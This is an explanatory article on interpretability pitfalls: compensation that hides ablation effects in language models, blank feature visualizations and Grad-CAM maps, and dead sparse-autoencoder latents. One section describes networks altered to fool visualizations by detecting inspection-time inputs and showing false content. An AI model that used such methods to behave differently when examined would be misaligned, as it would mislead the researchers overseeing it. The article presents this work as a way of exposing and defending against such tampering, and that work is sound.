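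A third unit, $c$, whose output goes nowhere, would also have no effect when removed alone. To tell $b$ from $c$, the researcher has to remove $a$ first. Removing $b$ then lowers the output by 1, while removing $c$ still does nothing. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that studying the intact network more closely can't always solve this problem, because a backup and an irrelevant component can have the same activation, the same gradient and the same effect when removed alone.

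The random subsets that Kramár and colleagues used would hint at the redundancy. If each unit enters a subset with probability 0.1, changing the units in a subset that contains $a$ lowers the output by 0.1 on average, because a tenth of those subsets also contain $b$, while changing those in a subset without $a$ never lowers it.

Restoring units instead of removing them also helps. If both units start at zero, restoring either one raises the output from 0 to 1. If the output is the minimum of the two units instead of the maximum, removing either one lowers it to 0, but restoring only one has no effect. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) uses this difference to classify connections in real models. For connections classified as alternatives, like the two inputs to the maximum, removing just one had little effect on the output.

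### Backup heads in GPT-2

A well-known case of redundancy in a language model comes from the name task. In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues traced how GPT-2 small solves it and found three "name mover" heads that copy the right name to the output. When they removed these heads, other heads, which they called "backup name movers", took over the copying.

Gong and colleagues found that the intact model's logit for the right name was 2.57 higher than for the wrong one. Removing all three name movers lowered this margin by only 0.28, or about 11%, while the direct contribution of the eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When the researchers removed the name movers but held the backups at their original outputs, the margin fell by a further 0.57, which is good evidence that the backups were compensating. Removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the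 sum of their separate effects.

Their search method follows the same logic as the toy example. It removes a chosen set of heads, then ranks each remaining head by how much more its removal matters than before. A randomly chosen backup head ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 60% when they ranked heads by the effect of removing each one alone. As a control, they started from 16 other sets of three heads, at similar depths, whose removal did similar damage, and the figure dropped to 40%. However, a researcher has to choose the first set, and the method worked less well on other groups of heads. Across twelve tests on those groups, its scores had an average correlation of only 0.12 with how much each head compensated.

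### How much do larger models compensate?

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, looked for compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model answering 1,209 factual prompts. They compared each layer's direct effect, the amount its own output adds to the answer's logit, with its total effect, the change in that logit when they replaced the layer's output. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, even though replacing a layer can also disrupt later ones.

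In the middle layers, later parts of the model restored about 70% of the lost logit. The compensation tracked the size of the direct effect most closely at layer 23 of 32, where the direct effect explained 92% of the variance in the compensation. Wang and colleagues had suspected that backup heads result from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. But McGrath and colleagues studied a model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the only cause.

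Compensation can occur without a backup taking over the lost component's function. McGrath and colleagues also found later layers that push down the answer that earlier layers push up. If an early component adds 1.0 to a logit and a later one then subtracts 0.7 in response, the net contribution is 0.3. Without the early component, the later one no longer subtracts 0.7, so the logit falls by only 0.3.

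Rushing and Nanda (2024) extended these tests to single attention heads and ordinary text in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*. They replaced each head's output with its output on unrelated text, and compared the change in the correct token's logit with the head's direct effect. Several models compensated for changes to many of their later-layer heads, but the compensation was incomplete on average and varied greatly from token to token. Replacing the output of a head that had supported the correct token sometimes made that token more likely.

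Part of the compensation came from the final layer normalization. Suppose the correct token has a logit of 15, of which one head contributes 0.5. If removing the head makes the vector entering the normalization 2% shorter, the normalization scales up what remains by about 2%. The logit is then roughly $14.5 \times 1.02 = 14.79$, a drop of 0.21 instead of 0.5. If the vector became 3.3% shorter, the drop would disappear, even though no other component had changed. Rushing and Nanda give a rough estimate that normalization offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average.

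The rest of the network usually compensates only partly for a changed component. A few components tend to matter far more than the others, so an important head will often still stand out after compensation reduces its measured effect. On a single prompt, however, compensation can be complete, so even an important head may show no effect.

### Backups or counterweights?

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that components that compensate when another fails are usually active all along, although the word "backup" suggests that they wait for the failure. They asked four language models whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for just over half of the difference between the two answers. They gradually weakened the signal in these neurons until it disappeared, then reversed it, and measured the contributions of later components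 at each stage.

As the core's signal weakened, most contributions changed in nearly a straight line, even for small reductions. A backup that switches on after a failure should instead stay flat and then rise. Of the 81 later components that the core could influence, 68 responded reliably, and 52 of those had opposed the core in the intact model and opposed it less as its signal weakened. Ahmad and colleagues call these components counterweights. In GPT-2's name task, seven of the ten heads they could test also followed a straight line, and all seven were counterweights.

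They chose the components in the true-or-false task because these promote or suppress words related to truth, so the proportions may not apply to other components. But their account fits several earlier results. The backup heads in GPT-2 already contributed 0.57 before anyone removed the name movers, and their contribution grew as Gong and colleagues removed more name movers. *Copy Suppression* (2023) traces 39% of the compensation in the same task to two heads that normally suppress the predicted name.

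Weaker suppression explains less of the compensation in GPT-2 XL. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports that removing ten heads produced 0.97 logits of compensation, of which 0.51 came from components other than the known suppressing heads. Some of these components might also be counterweights, because only the change in their combined contribution was measured. Compensation also appeared when rounding the heads' weights to 4 bits damaged the heads but left them active.

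Some mechanisms seem to have no substitute. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) describes removing the circuit that distinguished living from non-living things in four models, then searching for a second one. The search found almost nothing, though it could have missed a backup spread over many connections.

### Zeros that depend on the test

Even without redundancy, the choice of metric can hide an effect. Suppose a component raises the right answer's lead over the only alternative from 5 logits to 8. Removing it lowers the probability of the right answer from 99.97% to 99.33% but leaves accuracy at 100%, so measuring only accuracy would show no effect. Measuring the difference between two logits can also hide an effect. If a head raises the logits of "Mary" and "John" equally, removing it doesn't change the difference, even if the model can't predict a name at all without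 it.

Replacing a component's activation with its activation from another prompt can only have an effect if the prompts differ in what the component represents. A neuron that detects the "City: ... Country:" format has the same activation for Barcelona and Beijing, so swapping the two activations changes nothing. Averaging over prompts can also hide an effect. A component that adds 1 logit on half the prompts and subtracts 1 on the other half has an average effect of zero. Kramár and colleagues found components that mattered only for a particular name. An effect of 1.2 logits on only one of 120 prompts averages 0.01 logits.

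The result also depends on how much of the model the researcher patches. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) compared two film reviews that differed in an adjective and a verb. In an early layer, patching the activations at either word moved the answer about half as far as patching the whole layer, because the other word still affected the answer. If two words were fully redundant, like the two units joined by a maximum, patching either one alone would have no effect.

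Some methods learn which direction within an activation to patch, and these can show an effect where patching the whole activation shows none. This does not prove that the whole-activation result was a false negative. Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of patching an activation's perpendicular parts add up to the effect of patching the whole. If one part has a large effect and the whole has none, the other parts must cancel that effect. When they trained the method to match the effect of changing the whole input, instead of to produce the largest effect, most of the excess disappeared. An effect found only along a learned direction is therefore weak evidence that the network uses that part of the activation.

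Finally, the choice of replacement value can make the measured effect zero. If a neuron's activation is always close to 5, replacing it with its average changes almost nothing, but replacing it with zero might change the output a lot. If a head's output is already close to zero, as is common for heads that attend mainly to the first token, setting it to zero will have little effect. In the true-or-false task, patching in an activation from another true statement might leave the core neurons' signal almost unchanged. Ahmad and colleagues found that replacing activations with zero or with their average reduced the signal by different amounts on different prompts, so the same procedure can be a stronger test on some prompts than on others.

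The choice of replacement value may often matter less in practice than these examples suggest. Across six tasks, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compared replacing whole circuits with zero and with the average, and found that the resulting drops in accuracy were highly correlated. But a search had already identified those circuits as important, so the comparison provides little evidence about components whose measured effect is zero.

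## Why does a feature visualization or heatmap come out blank?

Most feature visualizations and heatmaps depend on gradients. A visualization can get stuck because the unit is off for the starting image. A heatmap can come out blank for a similar reason, or because the method sets negative values to zero before displaying them.

### Gradient ascent from noise

Feature visualization repeatedly moves the pixels of a noise image along the gradient of the chosen unit's activation. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) used 2,560 steps for most of the images in *Feature Visualization*.

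Feature visualization can target a neuron at one position in the image or a whole channel, summed over all positions. If a single ReLU neuron is off for the starting noise, it passes back no gradient, for the same reason that a dead unit can't learn. Optimization is less likely to get stuck with a channel, because the channel only has to be on at one position.

A stuck visualization looks different depending on the settings. In the simplest case, it is just the starting noise. If the software also blurs the image slightly after each step, as many versions do to suppress noise, the image gradually turns a uniform grey. Some software divides the gradient by its length to make all steps equally large. When the gradient is zero, this means dividing by zero, which produces invalid pixels unless the code handles that case. Other methods build the image with a generator trained on photographs, so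 a stuck visualization could look quite realistic because the starting image already does.

A visualization can also be noisy because the search succeeded. Olah and colleagues found that unconstrained optimization tends to produce fine, meaningless patterns to which the network responds strongly. If the final activation is still zero, the search never got started, but if it is high, the unit does respond to the image. In that case, the researcher needs constraints that favour more natural images, such as randomly shifting and rotating the image slightly before each step.

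### Getting a gradient to a silent unit

The simplest remedy is to maximize the pre-activation instead of the activation. The live unit in the two-pixel example is $a = \max(0,\, x_1 + 2x_2 - 2)$. If both pixels start at 0.1, the pre-activation is $-1.7$, so the activation's gradient is zero, but the pre-activation's gradient is $(1, 2)$. With a step size of 0.1, each step raises the pre-activation by 0.5, and the unit turns on at the fourth step.

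In a deep network, using the chosen unit's pre-activation may not be enough, because earlier units can be off too. If they block every path from the image to the chosen unit, the gradient of its pre-activation with respect to the pixels is also zero.

Lucid, the software library that accompanies Olah and colleagues' article, deals with this by letting some gradient through closed ReLUs. *Source code for visual.redirect_relu*, a PyTorch version of the same fix, applies it only during the first 16 steps. At each layer, the code computes the ordinary gradient and keeps it if any part is nonzero. Otherwise, it passes the incoming gradient through the closed ReLUs as if they were open, except where this would push a closed unit's pre-activation lower.

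Sixteen steps may be too few. With a step size of 0.01 in the two-pixel example, the pre-activation rises by only 0.05 per step. It is still at $-0.9$ when the ordinary rule returns, so the visualization gets stuck again.

A researcher can also start from a photograph on which the unit already fires, but this can't help with a unit that is inactive on every available photograph. The finished image can also mislead, because changes too small for people to see sometimes raise an activation a great deal. The image then still looks like the photograph, whatever the unit responds to.

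Linse and colleagues tested ProxyGrad, their method of giving closed ReLUs a positive slope in the gradient only, on the class outputs of ResNet18, an image classifier. These are the approximate average activations of the finished images:

| Steps | Blur and small rotations | Ordinary gradient | ProxyGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | no | 40 | 50 |
| 10 | yes | 30 | 40 |
| 500 | no | 300 | 330 |
| 500 | yes | 100 | 130 |

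All steps had the same length, so ProxyGrad must have found better directions. Using the positive slope to compute the output as well generally gave lower activations than the ordinary method. But the experiment doesn't show that ProxyGrad can activate a silent unit, because the ordinary gradient also raised these class outputs within ten steps, so it can't have been zero. Too steep a slope can also add misleading content. At 0.3, the image for the class "poncho" showed something like animal faces.

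A search can also end at the wrong image without the gradient ever being zero. Linse and colleagues give an example that, for a single pixel $x$ between $-1$ (black) and 1 (white), amounts to

$$f(x) = \mathrm{LReLU}(x) + \mathrm{LReLU}(-0.2x),$$

where the leaky ReLU multiplies negative numbers by 0.1 instead of setting them to zero. A white pixel gives 0.98 and a black one only 0.1. But for negative $x$ the slope is $-0.1$, so a pixel that starts slightly darker than mid-grey ends up black.

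If all these methods fail, the researcher has a set of images that don't activate the unit and the highest pre-activation any of them produced. Only an upper bound on the pre-activation, calculated from the weights, could prove that the unit is dead.

### How Grad-CAM produces a blank map

Grad-CAM is a heatmap method for image classifiers that Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, introduced. It uses the activation maps of a convolutional layer, normally the last one. Each channel $k$ has a map $A^k$, a small grid with one activation per position. The software computes the gradient of the class score $y^c$ with respect to every cell and averages it over the $Z$ cells of each map, which gives one weight per channel:

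$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}.$$

It then adds up the weighted maps, sets negative values to zero and enlarges the result to the size of the image:

$$L_{ij} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k_{ij}\Big).$$

Suppose that two channels have activations of 2 and 1 in one cell, and weights of $-0.5$ and 0.3. The weighted sum is $-1.0 + 0.3 = -0.7$, so the map shows 0. If every cell is like this, the whole map is blank. The weights rely on a linear approximation of the rest of the network, so a blank map means that, under this approximation, there is no net positive evidence for the class at any position. Some channels may still support the class, as the second does here, but be outweighed by others.

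Selvaraju and colleagues remove the negative values because they want only the regions that support the class, and negative regions probably belong to other classes. Without this step, the maps sometimes highlighted other objects too and were worse at locating the right one.

A map can be correctly blank even when the prediction is confident. In classifiers that average each channel over its grid and then apply a single linear layer, the class score is the sum of the map before clipping, plus any bias. If every cell is negative, the image evidence counts against the class, but the class can still win if the other scores are lower. With two classes that score $-1$ and $-5$, the first gets a probability of 98%.

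In other networks, a map can be blank even though all the evidence is positive. *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (Draelos and Carin, 2020) traces this kind of error to Grad-CAM's averaging of the gradients. Suppose a channel has activations of 2 and 0 at two positions, with gradients of 1 and $-3$. Grad-CAM multiplies both activations by the average gradient, $-1$, to get $-2$ and 0, then clips negative values to zero, so the map is blank. HiResCAM multiplies each activation by its own gradient, which gives 2 and 0, so the map shows that the first position supports the class. The paper proves that HiResCAM highlights the positions that increase the class score if only one fully connected layer follows the last convolutional layer, a guarantee that Grad-CAM lacks.

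The weights can also be poor estimates of a channel's effect. In one example, *Score-CAM* (2019) kept only the image region that each of three channels highlighted. The channel with the largest weight did not produce the largest increase in the class score.

### Finding the factor that is zero

In *GradCam*, a thread on the PyTorch forum, a user describes a small network that correctly classified a handwritten 4 with a probability of 0.999, but the Grad-CAM map for that class was blank. When the user removed the final ReLU, the map had values as low as $-50$.

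The reply suggests that the output may be saturated and recommends inspecting the activations and gradients separately. Values of $-50$ already rule out silent channels and zero gradients, either of which would have made the sum zero. Averaging across positions could also be the cause, because the network's first fully connected layer has separate weights for each position.

Printing the intermediate values narrows down the cause of a blank map:

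| Activation maps | Gradients before averaging | Channel weights | Sum before clipping | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all zero | any | any | zero | the channels are silent on this image |
| some nonzero | missing or all zero | missing or zero | missing or zero | software fault, saturation or rounding |
| some nonzero | some nonzero | all zero | zero | positive and negative gradients cancel in the average |
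| some nonzero | some nonzero | some nonzero | negative or zero | no net positive evidence in the linear estimate |
| some nonzero | some nonzero | some nonzero | positive in places | the display is hiding small values |

*Explaining AI-Image Detection* (Kuturin, Sotnikov et al., 2026) reports several kinds of empty map from a comparison of heatmap methods. The methods were tested on a detector of AI-generated images among product-review photographs. One method needs gradients from the attention layers, but the software returned none, so every map was zero. This was clearly a fault of the tool. A version of Grad-CAM also returned an all-zero map for 7 of 200 photographs that had been partly edited with AI.

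RISE, which needs no gradients, hides random parts of the image and weights each random mask by the detector's output. An earlier version of the detector classified 96 of 100 edited photographs as real, and the RISE maps for exactly those 96 had no positive values. The maps correctly showed that the detector had found no evidence of AI, even though its classifications were wrong.

This explanation did not fully account for the results on the improved detector. The detector flagged 75 of the 200 edited photographs, but only 5 of the RISE maps had any positive values. The order of the values was still informative. When Kuturin and colleagues blurred the regions that RISE ranked highest, the detector's score fell more than when they blurred random ones, and no other method did better on this test. A display showing only positive values would have hidden this ranking in nearly all the maps. However,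 they tested the improved detector only with blurring, and on the earlier detector, removing regions in a different way had reversed the results for some methods.

Benchmarks can hide blank maps by excluding them. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) discarded the images for which Grad-CAM returned only zeros, so Grad-CAM's scores cover only the images for which it returned a nonzero map. Kuturin and colleagues reported their results both ways. Their combined method scored 0.466 for locating the edits when they excluded the photographs that the detector missed, and 0.200 when they counted those photographs as zero.

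### How rescaling hides or creates a pattern

Before displaying a map, software usually rescales it to run from 0 to 1:

$$L_{\text{norm}} = \frac{L - \min(L)}{\max(L) - \min(L) + \varepsilon}.$$

The small constant $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero, but it also determines whether a faint map is visible. If the raw values span a range of $10^{-9}$ and $\varepsilon$ is $10^{-8}$, the brightest point reaches only 0.09 and the map looks black. With $\varepsilon = 10^{-12}$, it reaches 0.999 and the same map looks vivid.

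*Visual Explanations from Deep Networks via Riemann-Stieltjes Integrated Gradient-based Localization* (2022) examined this problem on 12,525 photographs that the classifier VGG-19 had labelled correctly. The paper calls a map dark if its brightest point is below 0.5 after rescaling, which happens when the range of raw values is smaller than $\varepsilon$. Grad-CAM produced dark maps when the predicted probability was close to 1. The researchers had applied it to probabilities. Applying it to the scores before the softmax, as Selvaraju and colleagues did, avoids the problem.

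Rescaling can also make a nearly empty map look meaningful. If each map has its own scale, one with a maximum of 0.0008 looks as bright as one with a maximum of 8. *Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation* (2024) recommends using one scale for the whole set, based on the 99th percentile so a few extreme values don't set it. *Visual-TCAV* (2024), which maps where a chosen concept appears in an image, found that scaling each map separately substantially increased the values on images without the concept. Printing the largest raw value beside each map would show which ones are nearly empty.

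Bright regions can be misleading even when heatmaps share a common scale. In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls* (2024), Grad-CAM highlighted parts of an image that a specially constructed classifier could not use.

### Networks altered to mislead a visualization

An attacker who controls the network can choose what a visualization shows. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, demonstrated this by adding a small circuit to Inception-V1, an image classifier. Suppose unit $F$ responds to feathers and unit $D$ to doughnuts. A small added classifier, $E$, outputs 1 for photographs and 0 for the artificial images that arise during visualization. With a large constant $k$, the circuit in effect computes

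$$A = \mathrm{ReLU}(D - kE) + \mathrm{ReLU}\big(F - k(1-E)\big).$$

For a photograph, the first term is zero and $A$ equals $F$, so the new unit responds to feathers. During visualization, the second term is zero and $A$ equals $D$, so the picture shows a doughnut. The researchers could make the visualization show the Mona Lisa by replacing $D$ with a unit built to detect a chosen pattern. Altering every visualization in the last layer lowered the network's accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

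The same design could produce a blank visualization, although Geirhos and colleagues did not test this. If $D$ is always zero, both terms are zero during visualization and no gradient reaches the image. The unit would look dead, but running real photographs through the network would show that it still responds to feathers.

They also manipulated visualizations without using a separate classifier. In one layer of ResNet-50, they added units with biases so negative that none fired on any training image. Feature visualization usually produces far larger activations than photographs do, so the added units turned on and determined the result. All 512 visualizations in the layer became nearly identical, while accuracy did not change. Removing units that are silent on the training data should undo this manipulation.

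Geirhos and colleagues recommend checking visualizations against real images, but this isn't a complete defence either. *From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits* (2024) presents an attack that changes both the artificial images and the photographs researchers would use to interpret a unit.

### Visualizations of unaltered networks

Visualizations may also be a poor guide to networks that nobody has tampered with. Geirhos and colleagues generated images for the classes of an ordinary Inception-V1 and compared the activations they produced in each layer with those from photographs. On their similarity scale, two photographs of the same class scored 1 and two of different classes scored 0. The visualizations scored close to 0 in the first two thirds of the layers, where an image generated for "cat" was about as similar to a photograph of a cat as a photograph of an aeroplane was. The similarity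 increased only in the last third.

The researchers conclude that visualizations don't explain how the network processes photographs. Some difference in early layers is unsurprising, since the generated images have unusual colours and textures, but the mismatch continued into layers thought to detect parts of objects. The test covered only one network's class outputs, so it doesn't show how well visualizations describe units in the middle layers.

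*Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) applied feature visualization to a model that predicts brain activity. For a brain region known to respond to faces, the images looked like faces across repeated runs, which serves as a positive control for the method. The clearest face did not have the highest activation, so the paper recommends inspecting several runs instead of keeping only the one with the highest activation. It also warns that the generated images are more extreme than anything in natural data.

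Even a perfect search for the inputs that give a unit's lowest and highest outputs would leave much of the unit's behavior unknown. Geirhos and colleagues considered a researcher who knows exactly what those inputs and outputs are. For example, two units might each read one number between 0 and 1, and both output 0 at $x = 0$ and 1 at $x = 1$. The first stays below 0.01 until $x = 0.9$, while the second is above 0.99 by $x = 0.1$. Their visualizations are identical, but at $x = 0.5$ the first is almost off and the second is almost fully on.

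Geirhos and colleagues prove that, for neural networks in general, no method of reading feature visualizations can guarantee predicting a unit's output for a new image with an error smaller than half the range between its lowest and highest outputs. Always guessing the midpoint gives the same guarantee. No method can even reliably tell whether the output is closer to the maximum or the minimum for every network. This is a worst-case result, so visualizations may still support good predictions for many trained units, but researchers need other evidence to know which ones.

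Constant functions are an exception to this limit. If a unit's lowest and highest outputs are both zero, it outputs zero on every input. But a blank visualization only shows that one search found no output above zero, so the unit's highest output could still be higher.

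## Why do many sparse autoencoder latents never fire?

In some sparse autoencoders (SAEs), most latents are dead, meaning they never fire. A dead latent looks much like a dead neuron, but it is part of the SAE, not the network under study. Researchers record the network's activations with its weights fixed, then train the SAE on them. Deleting every dead latent would change neither the network nor the SAE's output.

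### How a latent gets stuck

Let $x$ be a vector of $d$ activations. The encoder turns it into $n$ latents, and the decoder uses them to build a reconstruction $\hat{x}$:

$$z = \phi\big(W_e(x - b) + b_e\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d\, z + b.$$

Row $i$ of $W_e$, written $w_i$, holds the encoder weights of latent $i$, and column $i$ of $W_d$ is the direction the latent adds to the reconstruction. All latents share the bias $b$, but each has its own entry in $b_e$. The function $\phi$ keeps most latents at zero. In a ReLU SAE, a penalty on the latents' total activation pushes them towards zero. A TopK SAE keeps the $k$ largest positive pre-activations and sets the rest to zero.

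Training reduces the squared error $\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2$, but a latent that is off on every input gets no gradient from this loss, like a dead ReLU unit. Its encoder weights and decoder direction therefore can't change. Changes in the inputs can't turn it back on either, because the inputs are activations from a network that is no longer being trained. The latent could still fire again if the shared bias $b$ moves or, in a TopK SAE, if the latents that rank above it become weaker.

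### Identical settings, different death rates

The share of dead latents varies widely between networks. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained TopK SAEs on language, vision, protein and genome models. With identical settings, almost no latents were dead on GPT-2, but 72% were dead on AlphaFold3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules. The team could train SAEs without dead latents on every language model in the comparison, but on many protein and vision models, even the best learning rate left most latents dead. The share also varied between layers of ESM3, a protein language model, from over 80% in early layers to under 20% in later ones.

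These differences between layers suggested that the cause was in the activations. In layers with many dead latents, a few of the $d$ activations were large and nearly the same on every input. Suppose one activation is always about 1,000, while the others vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. A latent with a weight of 0.01 on the large activation receives about $+10$ from it, and a latent with a weight of $-0.01$ receives about $-10$. If each latent's weight vector has length 1, the other activations together typically add or subtract only about 1, so the first latent always fires and the second never does.

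The same split works for any activations. Let $\mu$ be the average of $x$ over all inputs. With the biases at zero, as they are before training, the pre-activation of latent $i$ is

$$w_i \cdot x = \underbrace{w_i \cdot \mu}_{\text{constant}} + \underbrace{w_i \cdot (x - \mu)}_{\text{varies with the input}}.$$

Simon and colleagues compare the sizes of the two parts with the ratio

$$\gamma = \frac{\lVert \mu \rVert}{\lVert \sigma \rVert},$$

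where $\sigma$ lists the standard deviation of each activation. When $\gamma$ is large, the constant part usually decides whether a latent fires.

### The death rate before training

Each $w_i$ starts as a random direction of length 1, so across latents the constant part follows a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of $\lVert\mu\rVert/\sqrt{d}$. For a single latent, the varying part roughly follows a bell curve across inputs, with a standard deviation of about $\lVert\sigma\rVert/\sqrt{d}$. Its highest value among $N$ inputs is around $C$ standard deviations above zero, where $C = \Phi^{-1}(1 - 1/N)$ and $\Phi(z)$ is again the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. For 100,000 inputs, $C$ is 4.26.

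A latent in a ReLU SAE is dead if its constant part is so negative that even this highest value can't lift the sum above zero. The constant part must therefore be below $-C\lVert\sigma\rVert/\sqrt{d}$, which is $-C/\gamma$ of its own standard deviations. The expected share of dead latents is

$$P(\text{dead, ReLU}) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{C}{\gamma}\right).$$

In a TopK SAE, a positive pre-activation isn't enough, because the latent must also rank among the top $k$ on at least one input. When $\gamma$ is large, the latents with the largest constant parts take those places on almost every input. The threshold rises from zero to $t_k = \Phi^{-1}(1 - k/n)$ standard deviations of the constant part, so

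$$P(\text{dead, TopK}) \approx \Phi\!\left(t_k - \frac{C}{\gamma}\right).$$

With $k = 64$ and $n = 8{,}192$, $t_k$ is 2.42. The two formulas then give these death rates:

| $\gamma$ | Never above zero (ReLU) | Never in the top 64 (TopK) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001% | 3% |
| 3 | 8% | 84% |
| 15 | 39% | 98% |
| extremely large | 50% | 99.2% |

The TopK column includes the latents that never rise above zero. Its formula is accurate only when $\gamma$ is above about 3, so the 3% in the top row is a rough estimate. In the bottom row, half of all random directions point away from the mean, and only the 64 latents best aligned with it ever fire in a TopK SAE. AlphaFold3's $\gamma$ is about 15, and 98% of the latents were dead before training, as the formula predicts. The 72% reported above was measured after training.

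Simon and colleagues first tested the formulas on artificial activations, where they could set $\gamma$ directly. Death rates rose steadily with $\gamma$ and followed the same curves whether the researchers varied the mean or the spread. They then measured $\gamma$ and the initial death rate in 454 layers from 19 models. The rank correlation, which is 1 if both quantities put the layers in the same order, was 0.82 for ReLU death and 0.89 for TopK death. With so few models, the layers are far from independent, but the relationship also held within model families.

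These correlations require rescaling every token's activations to a standard size before measuring $\gamma$. Doubling a token's activations doubles every latent's pre-activation without changing their order, but large differences in size between tokens inflate $\sigma$. In the vision model DINOv3-7B, the correlation without rescaling was $-0.61$, so layers with a higher measured $\gamma$ tended to have fewer dead latents.

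The formulas also assume that activations follow a bell curve, but some activations take extreme values more often than a bell curve would predict. In layer 29 of ESM3, the highest value of the varying part was typically 8 standard deviations, instead of the expected 4.26. At $\gamma = 10$, that would lower the ReLU death rate from 34% to 21%. In some layers of ESM3 and a related model, ESM2, Simon and colleagues found 5–15% fewer ReLU deaths than the formula predicts.

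### Why training is slow to revive them

The bias $b$ could cancel the constant part by moving to $\mu$, so training should eventually fix the problem. Simon and colleagues tracked this process in artificial activations. At $\gamma = 20$, latents that had positive pre-activations but never reached the top $k$ recovered within about 200,000 training steps, as the live latents weakened and freed places in the top $k$. Latents whose pre-activations were always negative recovered much more slowly, and with the bias frozen, they never recovered.

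The bias moved toward the mean much more slowly at higher $\gamma$. With $\gamma$ at 5 or below, it covered about 99% of the distance within roughly 200,000 steps. After two million steps, it had covered about 90% with $\gamma$ at 20, but only 50–70% with $\gamma$ at 30 and above, where 75–90% of latents were still dead.

Part of the reason is that a weight multiplies its input but a bias doesn't. If an activation is always near 1,000, changing its weight by 0.001 shifts the pre-activation by 1, whereas the bias has to move the full 1,000 to match the activation's mean. The live latents therefore learn to reconstruct the mean first, which removes most of the error that would have moved the bias. When the researchers froze all the weights at $\gamma = 20$, the bias got 99% of the way to the mean in about 120,000 steps. When the weights were also learning, it had got only 87% of the way after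 a million steps.

Recovery can also create new dead latents. Once the live latents have reconstructed the mean, their pre-activations fall, and some drop below zero. At $\gamma = 20$, these new deaths offset about half of the TopK recoveries. At $\gamma = 30$, they offset nearly all of them, so the total number of dead latents barely changed, although many individual latents had switched between live and dead. The same thing happened on real activations. In one layer of the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5, the share of latents excluded only by the top-$k$ rule fell by 79 percentage points, while the share with permanently negative pre-activations rose by 76.

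Recovery time depends on the absolute size of the mean as well as on $\gamma$. AlphaFold3 and layer 9 of ESM3 both have a $\gamma$ of about 15 and start with about 98% of latents dead. But AlphaFold3's mean is about 160 times larger in absolute terms, so the bias has to move much further and recovery is slower.

### Resampling and auxiliary losses

The usual remedies for dead latents give them a training signal they otherwise lack. Resampling periodically resets their weights to point towards inputs that the SAE reconstructs badly. An auxiliary loss called AuxK trains dead latents to reconstruct the error that the live ones leave.

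AuxK applies a ReLU to the dead latents before using them, so a latent with a negative pre-activation still gets no gradient. Simon and colleagues found that AuxK didn't make the bias learn faster. It helped mainly by keeping the pre-activations of recovering latents from falling below zero. This made a large difference when $\gamma$ was between about 10 and 20, but not at 30 or above, where most of the remaining dead latents had negative pre-activations from the start. In the middle layer of ESM3, where $\gamma$ is about 8, AuxK reduced the share of dead latents after training from around 75% to around 25%.

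### Subtracting the mean

If the constant part kills latents, removing it should prevent the deaths. Simon and colleagues removed it by setting $b$ to the centre of the activations before training, so that the encoder sees only $x - \mu$. Without any auxiliary loss, the initial death rate fell from 98% to under 5% on AlphaFold3 and from 83% to nearly zero on ESM3. In ESM3's middle layer, it stayed near zero throughout training. Because only the offset changed, this is much stronger evidence for the explanation than the correlations are.

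The average can be a poor choice of centre. In four of the 19 models, a few tokens with huge activations pulled the average far from typical tokens. In one layer of the vision model DINOv3-B, subtracting the average raised the initial death rate from 57.6% to 91.7%. Subtracting the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the activations, lowered it to 0.0%.

Other researchers had centred activations before, but inconsistently and without explaining when it matters. Centring remains common. For example, in *Explanations that Transfer*, Bouchacourt and Brison (2026) also start the bias at the geometric median in SAEs for medical search.

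### When activations vary in only a few directions

On Evo1, a model of DNA sequences, centring reduced the share of dead latents at the start of training from 96% to 73%, but about 58% were still dead after training. Four directions contain 99% of the variance in Evo1's 4,096-dimensional activations. Latents aligned with those directions have pre-activations that vary widely, so they fill the top $k$ on nearly every input, while the other latents vary too little to outrank them.

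The effective rank measures how evenly the variance is spread. If $p_i$ is the share of the total variance along the $i$-th principal component (one of a set of perpendicular directions, ordered by how much the data vary along them), then

$$\text{effective rank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big).$$

It equals 10 if ten directions share the variance equally, and 1 if a single direction has all of it. For each model in the table, Simon and colleagues picked the layer where centring left the most dead latents. The death rates are for TopK SAEs before training:

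| Model | Data | Effective rank (% of dimensions) | Dead without centring | Dead with centring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | text | 37.5 | 3.6% | 0.0% |
| GPT-2 | text | 45.5 | 32.7% | 0.0% |
| ModernBERT | text | 37.6 | 67.5% | 0.0% |
| DINOv3-B | images | 2.9 | 86.4% | 1.0% |
| DINOv3-7B | images | 0.12 | 74.6% | 23.5% |
| ESM3 | proteins | 1.4 | 98.9% | 20.8% |
| Evo1 | genomes | 0.07 | 95.9% | 73.0% |

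The type of data is only a rough guide. ModernBERT is a language model, yet two thirds of the latents in this layer started out dead. Its activations have a large offset but vary in many directions, so centring them was enough to fix this.

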